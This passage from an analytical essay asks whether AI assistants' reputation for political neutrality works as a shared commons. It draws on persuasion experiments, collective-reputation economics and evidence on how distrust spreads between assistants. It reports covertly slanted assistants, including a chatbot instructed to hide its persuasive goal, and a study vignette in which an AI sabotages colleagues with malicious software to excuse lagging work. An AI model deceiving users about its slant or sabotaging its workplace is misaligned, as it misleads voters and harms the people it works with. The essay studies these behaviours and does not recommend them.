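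The 28% measures the effect of one warning. The share of ChatGPT's influence that depends on perceived neutrality could be higher, because some people in the control group, especially Republicans, already thought ChatGPT was biased against their party, and some people who read the warning may not have believed it. The share could also be lower, because the warning described ChatGPT as hostile, which is worse than merely not being neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test an assistant biased towards the participant's own party, and such an assistant might lose no influence.

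### Imperfection and intent

The general warning in that experiment failed, but a different general warning worked well in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, GPT-4.1 tried to change people's minds about housing policy, and Grok 4.5 tried to change their minds on 15 political questions. Some participants first read that language models can make honest mistakes but can also have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

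Orchinik and Rand estimate that such warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with an interval of 37% to 60%. That figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages percentage reductions across topics. On a 100-point scale, the warnings reduced an average shift of about 8 points by about 2, which is closer to a quarter. Adding which way the model would argue to the general warning made no detectable difference.

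The wording probably explains much of the difference in effect between the two general warnings. DiGiuseppe and Robison's text described bias as a remaining flaw that companies were trying to fix, while Orchinik and Rand's raised the possibility that the model was trying to manipulate the reader. People seem to tolerate an imperfect source much more readily than a manipulative one, so honesty may matter more than technical impartiality. The experiments also used different topics, though, which may explain some of the difference.

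*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. With no label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. With a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, it rose by 13.1. People learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of participants in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, and its members argued back more.

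Some of that drop may be a reaction to the attempted concealment rather than to the chatbot's partisanship. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told every group that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even participants without the disclosure had a fairly strong hint that the chatbot was partisan. It still moved them by 12.6 points. Either they didn't connect the campaign with the chatbot's answers, or knowing that a source has a side matters less than seeing in detail what it is trying to do.

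### Fact-checkers with a known side

An assistant can persuade some people even when they can see that its politics differ from theirs. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and was told to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. The researchers didn't tell participants that the chatbots were partisan, but showed them example sources, such as MSNBC and Mother Jones for one and Breitbart and Fox News for the other. Coloured badges in the answers also marked each source's political leaning. Most participants correctly identified each chatbot's leaning.

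In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four of the headlines with each chatbot and rated them again. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight.

When a chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second. When it correctly called a headline false, trust fell by 0.78 and 0.85. Mistakes were persuasive too. Trust fell by about one point when a chatbot called a true headline false, and rose by 0.45 and 0.27 when it called a false headline true.

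Political distance between the user and the chatbot made little difference. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot shared the user's politics, but He and colleagues call the difference negligible. The difference was larger only when the headline also favoured the other side. For example, a liberal gained less trust in a true headline that helped Republicans if the chatbot confirming it seemed far to the right. The arithmetic predicts this, since a liberal might expect a right-leaning chatbot to confirm such a headline anyway. By the same reasoning, a liberal should discount a right-leaning chatbot that calls a pro-Democratic headline false, but He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines.

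He and colleagues suggest that the machine heuristic may explain why politics mattered so little, but the study's design allows other explanations. Both chatbots were told to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, so a liberal who distrusted Breitbart could still see a source without an obvious party behind it. The chatbots also labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. And people may care less about whether a recent headline is accurate than about a belief they already hold, such as that immigrants take jobs from citizens.

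These findings conflict less with DiGiuseppe and Robison's than they first seem to. In both studies, assistants still persuaded people who saw them as political opponents, and nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's effect survived the strong warning. He and colleagues found that an opposed chatbot did about as well as a friendly one, but they didn't test one that seemed neutral, which might have done better than both. The findings still differ on whether an opposed source loses more persuasiveness than a friendly one. It may well lose more when it argues against someone's beliefs than when it checks a headline and cites its sources.

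In an older experiment, reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-3.5 to favour liberal or conservative positions without telling participants. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar political topics with it and divide a city budget. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Most participants opened the topic discussions with a question such as "What is a covenant marriage?", much as they would use a search engine.

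Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. This seems to contradict the experiments with warnings, but Fisher and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people to notice, and those who did may have differed in other ways. Timing may also matter. A warning before the conversation gives people a reason to argue from the start, whereas someone who notices the bias halfway through may already have accepted several of the chatbot's points.

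### How much of the influence depends on neutrality

In the experiments that gave people a reason to see an assistant as hostile or manipulative, its influence fell by roughly a quarter to a half. The second premise is therefore true in a moderate form. An assistant is less persuasive once people suspect it, but at least half of its influence probably comes from something other than a lack of suspicion, such as the amount of relevant information it can produce and its ability to answer each objection.

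Discrediting AI does not always reduce its influence. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A warning about AI as a source lowered general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the effect of a misleading article. Orchinik and Rand found the reverse, with less persuasion but no significant fall in general trust in AI. Trust surveys are therefore a poor guide to how much influence assistants have, since people may say they distrust AI and still accept what it tells them about a ballot measure.

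All these estimates come from people whom researchers paid or required to read an article or have a conversation. Outside an experiment, people can avoid a source they think is against them. When He and colleagues let participants choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. They also cite early evidence that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok for fact-checks over Perplexity, another AI answer tool. An openly partisan assistant would therefore mostly reach people who already agree with it, while one that seemed neutral could also reach its opponents. For a campaign trying to win over the other side's voters, this access could easily be worth more than the extra persuasiveness. The experiments with warnings don't measure this benefit because every participant had to talk to the chatbot.

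## In what sense a reputation can be a shared resource

Whoever runs an assistant that seems neutral gains extra influence. The case for protecting the reputation for neutrality also depends on whether honest deployers are also harmed when a partisan deployer misuses it. Economists have studied the same problem in fisheries, wine regions and fast-food chains.

### Whether a reputation is a commons

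A resource is a commons in the strict sense if it is hard to keep people from using it and each person's use leaves less for the others. An ocean fishery meets both conditions. Nobody can easily keep boats off the open sea, and a fish that one crew catches is gone for the rest. A lighthouse meets only the first condition, because its light guides any number of ships without getting dimmer.

The belief that assistants are neutral meets the first condition fairly well, because nobody owns it. OpenAI can stop a campaign from calling its app ChatGPT, and it can cut off a customer who breaks its usage policies, but a campaign that builds an app on a downloaded model can still benefit from the belief on the first day.

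The belief meets the second condition only when people misuse it, so the reputation is a commons only in that respect. Like the lighthouse, it isn't used up by fair use. A million fair answers leave users with as much trust as before, and probably more, since they have seen more evidence of fairness. But when users discover that an app has deceived them, they may trust the next one less.

Barnett and King argue in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), a study of the US chemical industry, that one company can damage an industry's reputation badly enough to threaten the others, although companies can't use it up as boats use up a fishery. Their example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Almost thirty years later, US regulators had still not approved another new plant.

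Misuse of a reputation is also harder to track than overfishing. A fishery manager can watch the stock decline from year to year, but a hidden slant may go unnoticed for years and then damage trust all at once when someone exposes it.

A reputation is a commons only if observers don't judge each company independently, as Barnett and King point out. Fisheries don't have this further requirement. In the housing-plan example from the previous section, suppose a voter knows that one in ten voting apps is rigged to say yes, but not which one. She should treat every app as having a 10% chance of being rigged. A yes from an honest app then raises her belief in the plan to about 75%, instead of the 80% it would reach if she could tell the app was honest, so honest apps lose influence because others are rigged.

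### Inheriting a bad name

Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give three reasons why outsiders lump companies in an industry together. The companies use similar technology, outsiders often lack the knowledge to tell them apart, and people remember extreme events better than ordinary ones. All three could apply to assistants. Many products run on the same few underlying models, users can't normally see a system prompt, and a scandal is easier to remember than routine fair answers.

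One company's misconduct can hurt others even if customers can tell them apart. Governments often apply one policy to a whole industry because that is easier to administer. Barnett and King describe how the US government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it couldn't work out which companies had contributed to them. A legislature alarmed by one rigged voting app might similarly restrict political answers from every chatbot.

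Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, built what was probably the first formal model of how a group's reputation affects its members' behaviour. He defines the reputation as a reflection of the members' average past conduct. It matters only when outsiders see individual records imperfectly. Outsiders would have no use for the group's average if they saw every record clearly, and members would have no reason to behave well to protect their reputations if outsiders saw nothing of their individual records.

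In the model, a customer meets a supplier she hasn't dealt with before and decides whether to trust him with an important job or only a minor one. Some suppliers always cheat, some never do, and the opportunists cheat when it pays. She may or may not find out that he has cheated before. In the simplest version, where her chance of finding out doesn't depend on how often he has cheated, opportunists stay honest if

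G < xδ(B − b).

Here G is the extra gain from cheating, x is the chance that a later customer finds out, and B − b is how much more a supplier earns from an important job than from a minor one. δ is the weight the supplier puts on the next period, which combines his patience with his chance of still being in business. If an important job earns him 50 more than a minor one, customers find out 40% of the time and δ is 0.9, an opportunist stays honest as long as the extra gain from cheating is less than 18. The owner of a voting app that will close after election day has a δ close to zero, so almost any gain would tempt him to cheat.

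This calculation holds only if customers trust a supplier with a clean record. But if most suppliers cheat, a clean record may only mean that nobody has caught the supplier yet, so customers stop offering important jobs to anyone. Suppliers then gain nothing by being honest, so opportunists cheat, and the customers' suspicion turns out to be right. The same group of people can settle into honesty or corruption, depending on its past.

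Tirole then supposes that cheating becomes so profitable for a single period that every opportunist does it, after which the gain returns to normal. The suppliers who cheated now have records of cheating and less to lose by continuing. Newcomers have clean records, but customers can't distinguish them from old cheats who escaped notice. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers find that honesty doesn't pay and start cheating too, as do those who follow them, so the cheating continues after everyone who started it has left. A crackdown that stops cheating for one period doesn't help, because customers need several clean periods before they trust anyone again.

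An honest assistant launched after a scandal could be distrusted as the newcomers are, and one clean election might not restore trust. But Tirole calls the failure of short crackdowns an example, not a general result, and distrust spreads to newcomers only if customers don't know how long a supplier has been in business. Anyone can look up when ChatGPT was launched. The record of a voting app that appeared last month is much harder to check, so honest new apps are more exposed to this problem than established assistants.

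A group's reputation may also depend on its worst member rather than its average one. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine companies, argues that this is increasingly true of industry reputations. If it is also true of AI assistants, the first rigged app to be exposed would do most of the damage to their shared reputation, leaving other deployers with little to protect by staying honest.

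### One developer and many deployers

Tirole's suppliers all have the same role, but in AI a few developers supply the models on which many deployers build. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2021) analyses businesses with this structure, such as franchises and licensed brands. In its model, a "global" player operates in every market and a different "local" player in each one. A fast-food franchisor, for example, supplies the beef to all its outlets, and each outlet cooks the hamburgers. Similarly, an AI developer trains the underlying model, and each deployer writes its own system prompt and chooses its own sources.

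A product is good only if both players make an effort, and customers can't see that effort. They later get a signal of quality, such as a review, that is sometimes wrong. If each product has its own name, customers judge it by its own reviews. If all the products share a name, customers see only the total number of good reviews, and they abandon the whole brand when that number is too low.

Pooling reviews makes it easier to discipline the global player, in this case a franchisor that supplies every outlet. Suppose a brand has one outlet in each of ten markets, and each outlet gets one review. A good product gets a bad review 10% of the time and a bad product 90% of the time, and customers desert the brand if at least five of the ten reviews are bad. When everyone makes an effort, customers desert the brand through bad luck only 0.16% of the time, compared with 10% if they relied on a single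 review. If the franchisor sends bad beef to all ten outlets, customers will almost certainly desert the brand.

But pooling also protects a careless outlet. If one outlet cuts corners while the other nine don't, the chance that customers desert the brand rises only from 0.16% to 0.76%. If the outlet traded under its own name, its chance of a bad review would rise from 10% to 90%. The franchisor would add the same 0.6 percentage points to the risk by cutting corners in a single market, but it would be risking its income from all ten markets, while the outlet risks its income from only one.

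Whether a shared name does more good than harm depends on who bears the cost of effort. Nocke and Strausz prove that if the global player bears all of it, a shared name works at least as well as separate names and usually better. If the global player is also patient enough, the losses caused by unreliable signals disappear as the brand grows. If the local players bear all the cost, a shared name is never better than separate names and is sometimes worse.

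When the global player and the local players both bear some of the costs, a shared name never does better than separate names if each player's share of the revenue matches its share of the costs. A shared name can do better only if the global player gives the local players a larger share of the revenue than that, so that they have more to lose if the brand fails. Suppose there are ten markets, costs come to half of revenue, and the local players bear 30% of the costs. For very patient players, Nocke and Strausz's formula gives the local players about 56% of the revenue.

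A brand can still grow too large. However patient local players are, they stop making an effort once the brand covers more than a certain number of markets, because each player then has too little effect on what happens to the brand. More patience raises this limit, but some loss remains even for a very large brand with very patient players and the best division of revenue. If local players bear 30% of the cost of effort, 30% of the loss under separate names remains.

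Nocke and Strausz cite a 2014 undercover report that exposed poor hygiene at Burger King outlets in Cologne, Germany. The company blamed the outlets, but customers associated the report with Burger King as a whole. An AI developer could face the same reaction if a rigged campaign app used its model and the public knew which model it was.

If people do confuse assistants with one another, these results suggest that the confusion has some benefit. A developer has a strong reason to keep its underlying model evenhanded, because a slant could show up in many products at once, but a deployer has much less reason to keep its own product evenhanded. The limit on brand size suggests that this problem gets worse when a developer lets thousands of customers build on its model.

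A campaign app differs from a hamburger outlet in three relevant ways. The outlet uses the franchisor's name, but a campaign app usually has its own, and its users may never learn which AI model it runs on. A larger share of the revenue gives the outlet a reason to behave because it wants to make money, but it would hardly change the plans of a campaign, which wants votes. Misconduct in the franchising model means saving effort, whereas slanting an assistant takes extra effort.

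Monitoring could make AI easier to police than Nocke and Strausz's model suggests, because they assume that players can't observe one another's effort. A developer that runs an AI system on its own servers may be able to inspect a deployer's system prompt and cut off access. It can't do either once the deployer has downloaded the system.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the AI business more directly but leaves out reputation. A general-purpose developer and one or more specialists first agree how to share revenue, then decide how much to invest. Each specialist improves the model for its own field, sells it without improving it, or stays out. Laufer and colleagues call specialists that sell the model without improving it free-riders, but these firms do not make customers distrust anyone else's product. A partisan deployer might, so reputation needs a separate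 analysis.

### When a shared name improves behaviour

Neeman, Öry and Yu (2017), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, find that sharing a name can give sellers a stronger reason to maintain quality. They explain that a seller whom everyone already trusts gains little from one more satisfied customer, so he is tempted to stop trying, which economists call milking a reputation.

Their example is a limousine company with two drivers, whose customers can read reviews of the last two rides. Suppose that only a competent driver who makes an effort can give a good ride, and that customers think each driver has an 80% chance of being competent. If the reviews name the driver, one good ride proves that he is competent, so his next ride can't improve his reputation.

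Now suppose the reviews leave out the names. After one good ride, the next customer knows that at least one driver is competent. She has a 50% chance of getting that driver, and otherwise she gets the other one, who still has an 80% chance of being competent. So she puts the chance that her driver is competent at 90%. A second good ride would raise it to 94%, so the drivers still have something to gain by making an effort.

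Drivers who share a name can also free-ride, because each benefits from the other's good rides later. In this example, a shared name gives drivers stronger incentives than separate names if they care mostly about the near future, or if effort almost always leads to a good ride. Neither a shared name nor a separate one would restrain a campaign app that is about to close.

Political answers also differ from limousine rides in that one fair answer doesn't prove that an assistant is evenhanded. A rigged assistant might answer most questions fairly, so one blatantly slanted answer reveals much more than one fair answer. Neeman and colleagues also examine a case in which one bad result proves that a seller is incompetent, and there the effect of customers' initial trust is reversed. If customers start with a great deal of trust, separate names give stronger incentives. A shared name helps if they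 start with very little trust and sellers aren't too patient, because customers don't know which seller caused a bad result, and both sellers have reason to try to rebuild trust. For assistants, then, a shared name would help mainly when users have little trust in them to begin with.

Small producers may also benefit from a shared name. *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) argues that it gives customers more evidence of past quality, which can motivate producers too small to build a reputation alone. A local civic group with an honest voting assistant might benefit this way, since few people will ever hear of the group itself.

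Free-riding can even lead other members of a group to do better work. In *Collective Quality*, a model by Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024), experts identify some of the good products, and buyers judge the rest by the group's average. Careless producers lower that average, which makes an expert's approval worth more, so producers who can achieve quality cheaply try harder. Total quality can be higher than if each producer sold under its own name. But the best producers would earn more alone, and the group tends to break up unless its members agree to share money in a way that rewards quality.

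Fleckinger and colleagues focus on markets where good news comes out more readily than bad, such as wine, where critics praise good bottles and often ignore poor ones. They contrast this with Tirole's model, in which customers learn only of bad conduct. News about political slant seems closer to Tirole's case. Developers publish tests of evenhandedness, but a leaked prompt or an embarrassing screenshot probably reaches far more people. This makes a lasting loss of trust a more realistic worry for assistants than for wine.

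### Ten deployers with one reputation

A simple example shows when exploiting shared trust is profitable. Suppose ten deployers each earn 100 from the public's trust in assistants. One of them turns partisan, which earns it an extra 30 but destroys 100 of value, with the loss split equally among all ten. Its own share of the loss is 10, so it ends up 20 better off. The other nine lose 10 each, and the group as a whole is 70 worse off.

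The other nine face the same choice. Whatever the rest do, turning partisan gains a deployer 30 and loses it 10. If all ten do it, they destroy the full 1,000 that the trust was worth to them. Each gains 30 and loses 100, which leaves it 70 worse off than if they had all stayed honest. This is the tragedy of the commons, in which each user keeps the whole gain from overuse but bears only part of the loss.

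A deployer benefits on balance from exploiting the reputation when its own share of the damage is less than the gain divided by the total damage. Here that threshold is 30 divided by 100, or 0.3.

| Offender's share of the damage | Offender's net result | Net result for everyone else | Net result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +30 | −100 | −70 |
| 10% | +20 | −90 | −70 |
| 30% | 0 | −70 | −70 |
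| 50% | −20 | −50 | −70 |
| 100% | −70 | 0 | −70 |

Suppose a deployer can gain 30 by exploiting public trust in AI assistants, and doing so causes 100 in total damage. If all the damage falls on that deployer, the loss is enough to deter it and there is no commons problem. If deployers share the damage equally, the temptation arises once there are four of them, because each loses only 25. With three, each would lose about 33 and hold back. In practice the shares would be unequal. A company that earned half of all the income from public trust would lose 50 to gain 30, so it would have a good reason to behave, while a new app with no regular users would have almost nothing to lose.

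The example assumes that the public always finds out. If the chance of exposure is 50%, the expected damage is only 50, and the turn is profitable for any deployer that bears less than 60% of that damage. If the chance is below 30%, the turn is profitable even for a deployer that bears all the damage. Deployers as a group would then gain on average, but voters could still be badly misled, and the example leaves out this harm because it counts only what deployers earn.

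It also leaves out that the gain shrinks as trust falls, because a partisan assistant has influence only while people believe it. For the voter who knows how many of ten apps are rigged but not which ones, a yes raises her belief in the housing plan by about 25 points if one app is rigged, by 10 if five are, and not at all if all ten are.

Suppose the deployers turn partisan one after another, and each one's gain is proportional to the trust that remains, while each still destroys 100. The first gains 30 and the seventh gains 12. The eighth would gain only 9 and lose 10, so it stays evenhanded and 30% of the trust survives. But the damage may also shrink, since there is less trust left to destroy. If it shrinks at the same rate as the gain, the threshold stays at 0.3 and all ten turn partisan.

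A deployer may also be able to avoid its share of the blame. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) considers AI agents that sell services online and can switch identities. The agent's controller weighs what it could take by cheating once against the income it would lose and the cost of starting again. If a new identity costs little and customers return quickly, cheating can be profitable. A good reputation discourages cheating because the controller has more to lose, but also makes it more tempting because customers entrust more to the agent. A political consultant could likewise close a rigged voting app after one election and launch another before the next. The consultant would then bear almost none of the damage, unless voters had become suspicious of all new apps.

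The most important assumption is that the damage spreads equally. If users blame mainly the app that deceived them, the offender's share could easily exceed 0.3, and a deployer that plans to stay in business would no longer gain from the turn. Yue and Ingram note that a company avoids the commons problem if it can set itself apart from its industry, for instance through independent certification. They add that this is hard even for well-known companies, and that activists sometimes target better-behaved companies because those are more likely to give in.

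## How trust is lost and whether the loss spreads

Exploiting the public's trust in assistants creates a commons problem only if the damage reaches assistants that did nothing wrong. In the example of ten equal deployers, turning partisan benefits the offender if it bears less than 30% of the total damage, which happens once each of the other nine loses more than about 26% of what the offender loses. Nobody has measured this figure for political trust in assistants. Boycotts, surveys and experiments on other kinds of misconduct give some idea of it, and it seems to depend partly on why people lost trust.

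### Answers that look slanted

An assistant can lose its reputation for neutrality by giving accurate answers as well as by favouring one side. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity. Both assistants were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate than those from Democratic-leaning accounts, as were professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary users in earlier research. Users from both parties also requested checks on Republicans' posts more often than on Democrats'. A Republican on X would therefore see AI correct his own side repeatedly. He might conclude that it was partisan even if every correction was right, and because the corrections came from two companies' products, he might well blame AI in general.

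An assistant can also lose trust because of its connection to a partisan product, such as a campaign app that runs on the same model. Most people would learn of the connection only from a journalist or a political opponent.

### Accusations by politicians

Donald Trump has often called AI "woke", and in July 2025 he issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Elon Musk blames the left-wing bias he sees in AI on "woke" training data. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe this campaign and add that prominent Democrats have also questioned AI's neutrality, because models can reproduce human prejudices in their training data. Accusations like these concern AI in general, so they can damage trust in many assistants at once. Musk also has a commercial interest in persuading people that his competitors' assistants are biased.

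In the same month, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reports that he objected to how their chatbots had ranked the five most recent presidents when asked about antisemitism. The chatbots had put Trump last, citing the slur "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Bailey thought they should have considered the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states that Trump's first administration brokered.

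In his press release about the letters, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, the Missouri Attorney General demanded to know whether the companies had trained their chatbots to give biased results "while advertising themselves to be neutral", and threatened them with a claim of deceptive business practices. That threat works only against companies that say they are neutral, so it gives them a reason to stop saying so.

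Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* contrasts Bailey's letters with the work of Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman who was pursuing many of the same companies. Jordan complained that technology platforms suppress conservative views. Bailey complained, in effect, that chatbots did not suppress enough criticism of Trump, so an assistant could have satisfied both men only by favouring their side.

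Bailey accused four companies at once, each over its own product, so he could have lowered trust in all of them without any spillover. A fall in trust across several brands is therefore weak evidence that they share a reputation.

In the control group of DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The accusations may help explain this, though Republicans may also have noticed a slant themselves. But most people in the control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, even after a president had spent months complaining about woke AI.

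### The politics of the companies

People can also turn against an assistant because of what its owners do, even if they have no complaint about its answers. By early February 2026, left-wing organisers had started QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. According to Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT’ Movement*, one of the campaign's stated reasons was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that raises money to support Trump.

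The boycott grew at the end of that month, when OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a Pentagon contract. Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's terms, citing mass surveillance. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the contract's value at up to $200 million. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Boycott Threat After Pentagon Deal Sparks Online Backlash* reports estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that, on the Saturday after the announcement, people uninstalled ChatGPT's app at nearly four times the usual rate and US downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that people on social media gave Brockman's donation as one reason for leaving ChatGPT.

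The campaigners judged each company separately. Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026) reports that QuitGPT recommended Gemini and Claude as substitutes and strongly advised against Grok. They also focused on one company deliberately. The forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* quotes an argument for the boycott that compares it to the Montgomery bus boycott, which targeted one bus company in one city. Such a boycott can benefit a company's competitors, the opposite of what premise 3 predicts.

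However, the boycott was small compared with ChatGPT's user base. QuitGPT's figure of more than 2.5 million supporters included people who had only made a pledge or shared a post, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all of them used ChatGPT, they would be about 0.3% of its more than 900 million weekly users. Claude's gains may also be due as much to Anthropic's refusal as to anger at OpenAI.

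Much of that anger was about weapons and surveillance, and people who switched to punish a company for its ties to Trump may not have wanted a neutral assistant. If voters on each side moved to the companies they liked, average trust in assistants might not fall at all. But no assistant would still have the trust of both sides, and most trust surveys would not show the change.

### Whether people keep the brands apart

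There are signs of such a division on X. Renault and colleagues collected 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

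When both assistants rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. They strongly disagreed 13.6% of the time, with one calling a claim true and the other calling it false. In the remaining third of cases, they differed less sharply.

On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, too small a gap in a sample of that size to show that either was more accurate. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok that developers can access agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the version on X did, at a rate not significantly different from 64.0%.

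Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the assistants' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, which did not happen when they knew it came from Perplexity.

This suggests that the two assistants have separate reputations, because a single belief about all assistants would have produced the same reaction to both names. But Perplexity is much less well known. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports that 47% of 1,999 American users of AI assistants surveyed had heard of Perplexity, compared with 69% for Grok and 99% for ChatGPT. Many participants may have had no opinion of Perplexity and judged it as they would any AI. If so,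 only famous assistants have reputations of their own, and people would judge an obscure one, such as a campaign's new voting app, by the general reputation of AI assistants.

Loss of trust in one AI assistant can spread to others even when they have separate reputations. Someone can trust Grok less than Perplexity and still lose some trust in both after a scandal over Grok, just as a panic can hurt two banks with different credit ratings.

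Zou's survey contains evidence for both a shared reputation and separate ones. Among the users of each major assistant, between 35% and 37% said they trusted AI in general, so general trust barely varied by brand. Yet among people who ranked two companies by trust, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, and 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini. A ranking includes even slight preferences, so these figures don't show how much the reputations differ. Zou, who works for the company Profound, was also mainly interested in whether people trust companies with their data, rather than whether they see them as politically neutral.

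People who have used an assistant may be less likely to lose trust in it when another company has a scandal. Among Claude's users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Part of this gap must exist because people choose assistants they already trust. But if use also builds trust, regular users can weigh their own experience against bad news about another assistant, and the loss of trust should spread mostly to assistants that people haven't tried.

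### A warning about ChatGPT

DiGiuseppe and Robison found some evidence that distrust spreads. People who read their strong warning that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party later reported slightly less trust in AI chatbots generally (d = −0.10, 95% CI −0.17 to −0.04).

The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of −0.10 means that a randomly chosen person who read the warning would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The same warning had a larger effect (d = −0.31) on how persuasive people thought ChatGPT had been.

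Even this small fall may not be spillover. The warning was about "large language models like ChatGPT", so it covered other assistants as well. The trust question also used ChatGPT as its example of a chatbot, so people who had lost trust only in ChatGPT might have given a lower answer. The effect was larger (d = −0.24) on a question about whether policymakers should use "AI tools", which didn't mention ChatGPT. But participants had just seen a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician they probably disliked, which may have made them uneasy about politicians and AI in particular. Orchinik and Rand, whose warnings were about language models in general, found no significant fall in general trust.

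In the same experiment, adding the political donations and statements of the company's chief executive to the warning about training data reduced persuasion by only another 0.07 points on the 0-to-4 scale, which is within the margin of error.

### When one AI misbehaves

Other experiments tested spillover more directly, though with misconduct unrelated to politics. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had people read about an assistant in an office. In one version, it deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work, which got its colleagues into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software. Participants then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how likely the assistant was to act immorally, for instance by breaking the law. They rated the group it belonged to in the same way.

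In the first study, with 720 people, the assistant was an unnamed chatbot or human, and the group was chatbot assistants or human assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and the group was all AIs or all humans. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the sabotage.

| Who misbehaved | Increase for the offender | Increase for the group | Group's increase as a share of the offender's |
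|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Unnamed human assistant | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Ezal, a human | 2.88 | 0.10 (not significant) | 3% |

Both figures for AI are above 26%, the point at which turning partisan becomes profitable in the ten-deployer example. But that example is about lost income, and a harsher moral judgment may not drive away customers in the same proportion. Ezal was also fictional, so participants had no experience of it and no brand to blame. And a chatbot that sabotages its own office is much stranger than one that favours a candidate, so the sabotage may have made people wonder what else AI might do.

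Distrust caused by incompetence also seems to spread. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which one algorithm's poor predictions made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's because they expect algorithms to resemble one another more than humans do. In one of its 13 studies, people read that either an algorithm or a person working for the state of Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person in Kentucky was to make similar errors, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. No group rated the second algorithm without first reading about a failure,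 so the studies can't show how large the spillover was.

People generalised less when they had reason to think the algorithms differed. In another study, some participants learned that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. This reduced the expected likelihood of error from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. Developers of competing models could also argue that their models have little in common, but deployers whose products run on the same model could not honestly do so.

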